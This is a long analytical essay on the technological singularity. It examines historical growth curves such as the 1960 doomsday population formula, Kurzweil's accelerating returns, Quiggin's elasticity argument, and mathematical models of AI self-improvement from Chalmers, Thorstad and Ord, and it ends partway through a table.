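The best-known advocates don't treat the singularity as the last stage either. Kurzweil places another epoch after the merger of people and machines. In Smart's theory, the technological singularity leads to the developmental singularity, and perhaps to new universes after that. In an essay, Smart (2026) called the present transition with AI a "chrysalis", which is a middle stage. Hutter suggests a possible end point, a society of maximally intelligent individuals, but it would result from a long competition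 for computing resources.

A physical limit on computers would not necessarily end technology. Piano makers settled on the modern design in the nineteenth century, and composers are still finding new things to do with it. Smart would answer that new uses run out as well. He thinks classical music began to lose its inventiveness in the late 1800s because notes can be arranged in only so many pleasing ways. That judgement about music is contested, and it is weak evidence that minds at the limit of physics would run out of new uses for their technology, though he could be right about them.

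Technology could also end because minds no longer needed it. Olev Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts that technology is the final stage of intelligence, because an intellect that already had immortality, perfect memory and unlimited capacity to process information would have no use for a technological civilisation. It is hard to see how anyone would acquire those powers without technology, but he does show that the last stage of technology and the last stage of intelligence could be different.

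Technological growth might also fail. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles many times and then stops because it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Bess also tries to show that Kurzweil's forecast is absurd. He starts from the claim that a twentieth century's worth of progress would soon take only fourteen years, and then only seven. If the time keeps halving, the fifteenth such period lasts about eight hours.

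Bess attributes this result to exponential growth, but periods that keep halving produce hyperbolic growth. The periods add up to 28 years, at which point progress would become infinite, and Kurzweil denies that this will happen. The chain reaction is the better argument, because it shows that rapid growth can end without completing anything.

### A goal of history

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, believed that history has a goal. He thought evolution was drawing all minds together towards a final unity, which he called the Omega Point and identified with Christ. Kurzweil's last epoch, in which intelligence spreads through the universe and wakes it up, is much the same idea without the theology. Smart lists Teilhard among his predecessors, in a tradition of thinkers who suspect that the universe is partly purposeful but that natural processes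 are enough to explain its direction.

Chaisson draws on the same long history of rising complexity but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden asks whether the technological singularity is unique. Chaisson answers that there have been many singularities, including the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language. He thinks a technological singularity is probably coming, but calls it "highly unlikely the pinnacle or culmination" of cosmic evolution. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that some writers in Big History, which treats the history of the universe and of humanity as one story, call the coming change "Threshold 9", a name that likewise leaves room for later thresholds.

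Smart and Chaisson disagree partly about how to read the graph of energy rate density. Smart says the curve looks "effectively asymptotic" today, as if something of universal importance were about to happen. But that impression depends on the scale of the chart, as Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" does. Chaisson thinks the long curve is probably a sum of many S-shaped ones, each of which rises steeply and then levels off. He already sees signs of levelling in engines and aircraft.

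Chaisson argues convincingly that nothing in his data marks the singularity as the last transition. The data can't rule that out either, since the series could end at a physical limit even though every earlier transition had a successor. His reassurance that earlier transitions led to coexistence rather than dominance is less convincing, because a transition that is routine in the history of the universe can still be a catastrophe for the people living through it. Chaisson himself writes that most complex systems have gone extinct, and asks whether humankind will join them.

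Bess rejects the idea of a goal altogether. He compares Kurzweil and Teilhard with the German philosopher Hegel, who saw history as the return of a divine Spirit to itself. All three treat the universe as an acorn growing into an oak. Bess objects that nobody could confirm such a story without seeing the whole of history from outside. People know what an acorn becomes because they have seen others grow into oaks, but they have only one universe to observe.

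Bess adds that these stories have no sense of tragedy. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could have ended in nuclear war, and no law of development guaranteed that it wouldn't. He concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny, only choices it can get right or badly wrong.

Smart is more confident that progress survives disasters. The reader on Centauri Dreams pointed out that western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart answered that Rome's fall was a disaster for one set of organisations and priorities, but not much of a fall for civilisation. If even the collapse of the western Roman Empire doesn't count as a setback, it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against the trend.

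### Whether the idea is religious

Bess also says that visions like Kurzweil's are "grounded in faith rather than empirical observation", and that they offer redemption, a future that makes sense of past suffering. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the novelist David Brin (1998) imagined descendants "living almost like gods", with omniscience and near immortality. When such a story also includes a date for the great change and minds beyond human understanding, it looks much like a religious prophecy of the end times.

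The usual reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. Most of them accepted it after 1965, when radio astronomers reported detecting radiation left over from the early universe.

The reply is correct, but the charge is still useful. A person who hopes never to die has a motive to believe that the singularity will arrive within their lifetime, so their confidence is poor evidence that it will. This gives other people a reason to check the argument more carefully, and some parts are much easier to check than others. Researchers can try to measure how fast Good's feedback loop runs, but nobody has proposed a comparable measurement to show whether the universe has a purpose.

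## What historical growth curves show

Some of the evidence for a singularity comes from extrapolating long-term records of growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper published in *Science* in 1960, predicted that the human population would become infinite on that date, which has just passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for a formula that fit them. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population gets crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its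 size.

Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The formula that best matched the 24 estimates was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, when the formula divides by zero. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but the curve fit the population estimates well, with a typical gap of about 7%.

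Here are the formula's values beside United Nations estimates, in billions of people:

| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | no value | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. The population fell behind at about that time, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real figure. Even if the asymptote were five and a half years later, at the limit of the margin of error, the formula would still give about 33 billion people today.

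Population growth had fallen below the formula's rate by the late 1970s, about fifteen years before the total population fell below the formula's figure. According to the formula, population should have grown by 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell to about 1% by 2020. The total stayed above the formula's figure for longer because of the fast growth before the late 1970s.

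*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its omission of finite resources. The formula does omit them, but shortages were not the main reason growth slowed. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking site, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling birth rates, and births fell early and far in rich countries, where food was plentiful. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted to lower birth rates with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children, perhaps through heavy taxes on larger ones. The world average is now close to that number, mostly without any such mechanism.

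The formula also fails for the very distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed this, and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. They were nevertheless confident that the formula would hold for at least three more generations into the future.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

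In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a better economic explanation of the hyperbola. He started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food led to more surviving children rather than richer parents. The population's growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola much like the one from 1960.

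Kremer examined population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates tended to rise with population until recent decades. He also used a test that didn't depend on curve-fitting, comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

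Kremer's theory predicts that ranking, but it covers only five places, and they differed in other ways. For instance, Europe and Asia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have helped them even with a smaller population.

Kremer's account also explains how hyperbolic population growth could end. Once incomes rise well above subsistence, parents can have fewer children even as technology improves, so inventions no longer lead to more inventors. Economic output might still follow a hyperbola after population stops doing so, as long as something else, such as machines, takes over inventing. Researchers have therefore looked for a hyperbola in world economic output.

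In 2020 David Roodman fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years. The model could produce either ordinary or explosive growth, and the version that best matched the data gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a literal prediction of infinite output.

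Ben Garfinkel replied in the same year that the early data are too poor to support this conclusion. For most of history nobody recorded world output, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a guess about population by a guess about income per person, which they usually put near subsistence. A hyperbola in early output may therefore mostly reflect the hyperbola in population. Garfinkel also thought that the data might fit a different pattern, in which growth was roughly exponential for long periods and jumped to a higher rate with farming and again with industry. That pattern gives no reason to expect an asymptote, although a third jump would be possible.

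Recent data are much better, and they are evidence against continued hyperbolic growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and by about 3% a year over the next three decades. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as output rises, but the rate fell even though output is now several times larger than it was in 1973. World output may have grown roughly hyperbolically until the middle of the twentieth century, though the early evidence is weak, but it has not done so since.

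### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his case on information technology, which has grown much faster than population or the economy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law of accelerating returns as an exponential trend that supposedly proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". As an example of the feedback behind this trend, Kurzweil points out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers to work out many details of the next generation.

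In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, he turns this feedback into two equations. V is the computing power that a given amount of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

1. V = c₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = c₂V. The speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power.

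Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing is also growing exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to both spending and computing power. The percentage rate now rises exponentially too, which gives double exponential growth.

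The result depends heavily on the second equation, in which Kurzweil assumes that twice the computing power produces twice as much new knowledge every year, however much people already know. If the easy discoveries come first, growth will be slower than his equations imply. He notes that growth could also be faster, and that if dW/dt were proportional to W², knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. He rejects this version because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" with finite matter and energy, and because the double exponential matches the data.

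Finite matter and energy would eventually stop a double exponential as well. So his equations don't establish the shape of the curve independently of the data. He chose them partly because they produce the shape he had already found.

Kurzweil also claims that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, so that people will make twenty years' worth of progress, at the speed of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then another twenty years' worth in seven. In *Appendix L*, Bess halves these periods repeatedly until one lasts only eight hours. But if the rate doubles every decade, the periods don't keep halving. Successive periods, each with twenty years' worth of progress, last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth lasts about eleven months. The forecast is still extraordinary, since it adds up to nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress in a century, but it is not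 absurd in the way Bess says. The main problem with the claim is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general.

### Computing power for a thousand dollars

Kurzweil's chart of computing plots a measurable quantity, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, from 1900 onwards. He chose which machines to include. They belong to five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would form a straight line, his points curve upwards. By his account, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

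His appendix gives a formula for the curve. The number of calculations per second is 10 to the power of

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900 this gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or about one a day. For 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion per second, and for 2023, 10¹⁶ per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain.

The formula predicts that the computing power a dollar buys should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's own figure in his 2024 book is 11,200-fold, about a twentieth of that. The formula also predicts that the doubling time should have shrunk from about fourteen months to eleven, but by his figures it averaged about sixteen months over the whole period.

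The 11,200-fold improvement supports Kurzweil's claim that computing would keep growing exponentially. But the growth rate did not rise, which counts against the double exponential that distinguished accelerating returns from a long run of steady improvement.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil finds similar curves everywhere, including in economic output, the resolution of brain scans and the number of mobile phones. Mobile phones are an especially poor guide to the long run, because sales can multiply while most people have no phone, but growth has to slow once nearly everyone has one.

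### Milestones and the people who choose them

Kurzweil's other famous chart covers the whole history of life. Each point is a milestone, such as the first cells, the first mammals, stone tools, farming, writing, printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present, which seems to show that the gaps between great changes have been shrinking for billions of years.

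A simple rule for choosing milestones can produce this pattern. If a historian picks milestones from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who used the same rule in 1800 would have drawn the same line, ending in that year.

People tend to know far more about the past century than about any century of the Stone Age, and recent changes feel more important to them because they live with the results. In 2007 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had found a similar pattern in his own list of events, warned that it might reflect how people remember the past rather than how quickly the world changed.

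A straight line on these axes also conflicts with Kurzweil's own theory of exponential growth, because the line implies a special date and an exponential has none. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time remaining before the present, infinitely many milestones fit in before the present. That is a hyperbola with its asymptote at the date from which the chart counts backwards, so a literal reading places the singularity at the time the chart was drawn.

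Critics charged that Kurzweil had picked milestones to suit his theory. He replied with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists made by other people, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and shows much the same trend. This answers the charge, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because the people who compiled the lists were all looking back from about the same time.

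Some of the acceleration is surely real. Toolmakers produced much the same stone hand axes for over a million years, and our tendency to remember recent inventions better can't explain all of the difference between that pace and today's. But the chart can't show how much of the slope comes from history and how much from the choice of points.

Theodore Modis knew the problem firsthand, since he had collected many of the lists that Kurzweil used. In 2002 he reduced his lists to 28 standard milestones and treated them as equally important, so that he could use the time between milestones to measure the rate of change. This assumption is hard to defend because it requires the internet to matter about as much as the origin of many-celled life. Anyone who gives the internet less weight gets a flatter curve.

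### Curves that level off

Modis fitted two curves to his milestones, an exponential and an S-curve, which eventually levels off. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline from then on. The same milestones can therefore support either Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating change or a forecast of slowing change.

The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

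| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the difference is about 3%, much smaller than the errors in most historical data, so even an observer who measured the growth carefully over that time might not be able to tell that a ceiling existed.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that engineers move to a new technology when the old one reaches its limit, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, so a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He accepts that physical limits must eventually end the series, but he thinks they are so far off that they hardly matter for this century.

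One such change was under way when Kurzweil's book came out. A reader of Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) pointed out that Intel's fastest processor in November 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, only about a quarter faster than its best of two years earlier. Faster chips produced too much heat, so manufacturers put several processors on one chip instead. They later found that graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, were well suited to AI. Computing kept getting cheaper, as Kurzweil had predicted.

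This is good evidence for his reply, although graphics chips are still integrated circuits. The paradigm he expected next, three-dimensional computing with molecules, has not replaced them. Four replacements in a century suggest that engineers are good at finding new technologies, but they don't guarantee that another will always be physically possible.

### Why cheaper computing need not transform the economy

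Even if computing power followed Kurzweil's curve exactly, the rest of the economy might not keep up. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. Quiggin could download shelves of other books in minutes, but he thought progress outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". He wrote that the average American spent more time driving to shops and work than a generation earlier.

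Quiggin saw two possible results of ever cheaper computing. Computers might keep doing much the same things for almost nothing, in which case their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero. Or they might take over one industry after another, as they had with photography and music, and each industry would then improve as fast as computers do. He estimated that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% a year around 1990, once communications became digital. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would be close to what Kurzweil forecasts.

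Which of these happens depends on what economists call the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending stays the same. Here is what happens when the price of computing falls a thousandfold, as it would in twenty years if it halved every two years:

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending |
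|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | Falls to about 3% |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | Doubles |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | Rises 32-fold |

Small differences in elasticity therefore lead to very different economies. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps growth at its familiar rate of around 3% a year. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was a little above 1.

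Quiggin also suggested that exponential progress in computers could produce only slow progress in what people use them for, if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting. Steady improvement in forecasting takes exponential growth in computing power, so a thousandfold increase produces only a modestly better forecast. Quiggin originally called such problems "polynomial", a mistake he acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. The mistake doesn't undermine his economic argument, which requires only problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, and there are many of those.

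In response to the complaint about slow cars and slow post, advocates of the singularity say that advanced nanotechnology would let people assemble goods at home, atom by atom, and that people who had uploaded their minds could travel as signals. That would make transport matter less, but it depends on two further technologies. Computer prices are weak evidence about either, and neither exists more than twenty years later.

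Quiggin republished the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. He posted it again in November, when he applied the argument to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). The price of using AI models is falling fast, and the companies building data centres need demand to grow even faster. He thinks AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents existed. The alternative is that it transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves most others unchanged. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment, but says nobody can be sure.

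His argument is stronger as a warning about evidence than as a forecast. An elasticity measured when computers mostly stored records and sent messages may not apply to machines that can do most jobs. But his argument does show that a chart of falling prices, however accurate, can't establish a transformation of the economy.

### What a fitted curve can establish

A fitted curve can show that growth sped up over some period, and later data can rule out forecasts based on it. The 1960 formula deserves some credit for being precise enough to test, because most claims about a singularity are too vague to be proved wrong.

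Growth curves are a poor guide to when a singularity would occur. *End of the world in 2026?* found that the population data also fit a curve with an exponent of 1.17 reasonably well. That curve has its asymptote in about 2100, more than seventy years after 2026.

A predicted date can also seem more reliable than it is because successive estimates converge on it. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. The estimates kept improving until the decade in which the growth rate peaked and the formula began to fail. They could not have foreseen this from the previous nineteen centuries of data, because the cause was a change in how many children people had.

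*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that hyperbolic growth has since come back as a hypothesis about software. The failure of the population forecast doesn't refute this hypothesis, because population growth slowed when people chose to have smaller families, and software has no equivalent. But other limits, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, might slow software progress, and a curve fitted to past progress can't be used to predict whether they will.

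## What mathematical models of runaway growth show

Mathematical models of runaway growth start from a mechanism, Good's feedback loop, and derive its consequences, whereas a fitted curve extends a trend. David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010, and later models are mostly attempts to replace one of his premises with a number.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers separated three levels of machine intelligence. What he called AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

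1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the next two. He added the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban interferes.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as writing programs or training networks, they can soon improve it a little and build a machine more intelligent than any person. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method.

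The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more capable than its makers, it can build a machine at least 10% more capable than itself, and so on. Gains of 10% compound to about 11-fold after 25 generations, 117-fold after 50 and nearly 14,000-fold after 100. The thesis rules out a chain in which each gain is half the size of the last, a possibility that Good's version left open.

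Chalmers defended the thesis only briefly. He thought a 10% gain would probably lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation, because small differences in design ability already make large differences to what people design. His example compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with the average person, who designs nothing of importance.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

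David Thorstad objects, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that this is very little support for such a strong claim. Intelligence would have to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines were far beyond people, so an advocate needs evidence about that whole period of growth. The comparison with Turing is at best evidence about one step. It is also a favourable example, because Turing worked when nobody had built a general-purpose computer and the most basic ideas were still undiscovered.

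Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This shows that returns diminish, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Over the four decades or so that Bloom and his colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort still came with nearly five doublings of the transistor count. If each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled research effort, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. This feedback might occur with AI systems because, unlike transistors, they might be able to do research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence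 Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stopped improving.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as ideas. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains the problem with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

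Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is research labour, K is computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like bricklayers and bricks, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing. With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Research labour | Research output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
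| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 24 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

So a bottleneck of this kind rules out unlimited growth but may still allow a great deal of it. Research that went 32 times faster would fit a decade of work into less than four months. With ρ at −1, however, unlimited labour would only double output.

Nobody knows which value is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour can easily replace computing power in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models.

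Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis lacks support, but he doesn't show that it is false. Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how much research each improvement adds.

### The growth equation

Most recent models express that comparison in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is some measure of what AI systems can do, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes the returns. When A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r, so progress becomes twice as fast if r is 1, four times as fast if r is 2, and only about 1.4 times as fast if r is ½.

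Here is what happens to a quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year, for five values of r:

| r | Shape of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 6 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 |
| 1½ | Hyperbolic | 1.78 | 3.31 | Infinite at year 20 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.00 | Infinite at year 10 |

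Below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic and has an asymptote.

An exponent above 1 can still put the singularity far in the future. If r were 1.01 in this example, the asymptote would be a thousand years away, and for the first few decades nobody could tell the curve from an exponential.

The exponent comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

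dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and economists usually set it at 1 or less, so that twice as many researchers produce at most twice as much. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth in this equation is slower than exponential.

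AI changes this because better software can supply more researchers. Toby Ord explains in his August 2026 paper that if A is the efficiency of AI software, a company with fixed computing power can run twice as many artificial researchers whenever A doubles. L is then proportional to A, and substituting A for L gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β.

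Ord points out that this model describes a growing number of copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same, so it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as something like a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody has a good model of that.

### When growth reaches infinity

The equation oversimplifies growth, because any growth it produces that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord therefore replaces kA^r with f(A), which can be any function that gives the speed of progress at each level of ability.

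To find out whether A reaches infinity, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of size dA at speed f(A) takes dA/f(A), so the time for the whole climb from the starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at t*; otherwise A never becomes infinite. The speed must also stay above zero at every level of A, or growth stalls.

For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total time is exactly 1. For f(A) = A, it is infinite, because each doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them.

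The case f(A) = A log A lies in between. Starting from 2, the quantity first doubles in 0.69 units of time, and the next three doublings take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. Because the doublings keep getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential. But they shorten so slowly that infinitely many would take infinite time, so the quantity is finite at every date. A thousand doublings take about 7 units of time and a million take about 14. The quantity is about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three.

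Growth could follow this rule if A were the number of artificial researchers and sharing results made each one slightly more productive as their number grew, with productivity proportional to the logarithm of that number. After working this out, Ord found that Kurzweil had suggested the same rule in 2003, and that it produces Kurzweil's double exponential growth.

Growth at a rate of A log A also makes it hard to detect a singularity in advance. An economist who measured the exponent over a small range would get 1.14 when A was 1,000 and 1.07 when A was a million. Every measurement would be above 1, so the simple equation would imply a singularity that never arrives. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, although a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for one.

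He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would still not become infinite at any finite date. Claims that depend on continued acceleration need the same caution. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls it a "naive extrapolation" to say that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration compounds.

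### Generation time

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Engineers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about the gain in each round and doesn't mention how long the round takes, which matters more. Three cases differ in the length of their rounds. In the first, each round takes half as long as the one before. In the second, the rounds also halve in length, but only until they reach a minimum of 3 months. In the third, every round takes 12 months.

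| Rounds completed | Halving each time | Halving to a minimum of 3 months | Fixed at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 36 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 27 | 60 |
| 10 | 23.98 | 42 | 120 |
| Infinitely many | 24 | Never | Never |

Rounds that last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many of them finish by then. Even if every round adds the same gain, say one point on some score, the score passes every finite number before month 24.

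If each round of improvement takes 12 months, there is no singularity, however large the finite gain from each round. Even if every round made the system a thousand times better, only ten rounds would fit into ten years, and the system would reach about 10³⁰ times its starting level, which is very large but still finite.

Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Suppose the first round lasts 12 months and the later ones last a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. A hundred rounds take about five years and a million take about fourteen, but the total grows without limit as rounds are added. If the rounds instead shrink with the square of their number, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth of the first round's length, and so on, they all fit into about 20 months.

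Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches a singularity if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. If each gain is half the size of the last, the machines never get past a fixed level, even if they complete infinitely many rounds in 24 months.

No real process is likely to meet the condition on how long each round takes. In the halving example, the fifteenth round would have to take about half an hour. Ord notes that the loops in AI research vary enormously in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, improving how companies train models takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. But the fast loops affect only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

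Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought paper that better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient, so AI systems could keep shortening each round of their own development. That could greatly speed up progress, but Ord thinks the time per round would eventually reach some minimum.

He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, AI progress is exponential, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, though much faster than before. Eventually progress levels off at some ceiling. In the table's middle case, if every round doubled the system's ability, the second exponential phase would bring a 16-fold gain each year.

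An explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, people would face a decade's worth of progress every year. Such change might well be too fast to follow, so a technological singularity doesn't require a mathematical one. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### A singularity in the measure

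Even if a graph of AI progress rose toward infinity, the reason might be the choice of measure. Hutter made this point with a chess program, and Ord develops it with an ordinary engineering quantity, the mean time between failures.

Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its makers reduce this by one percentage point a month until it never fails:

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
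|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

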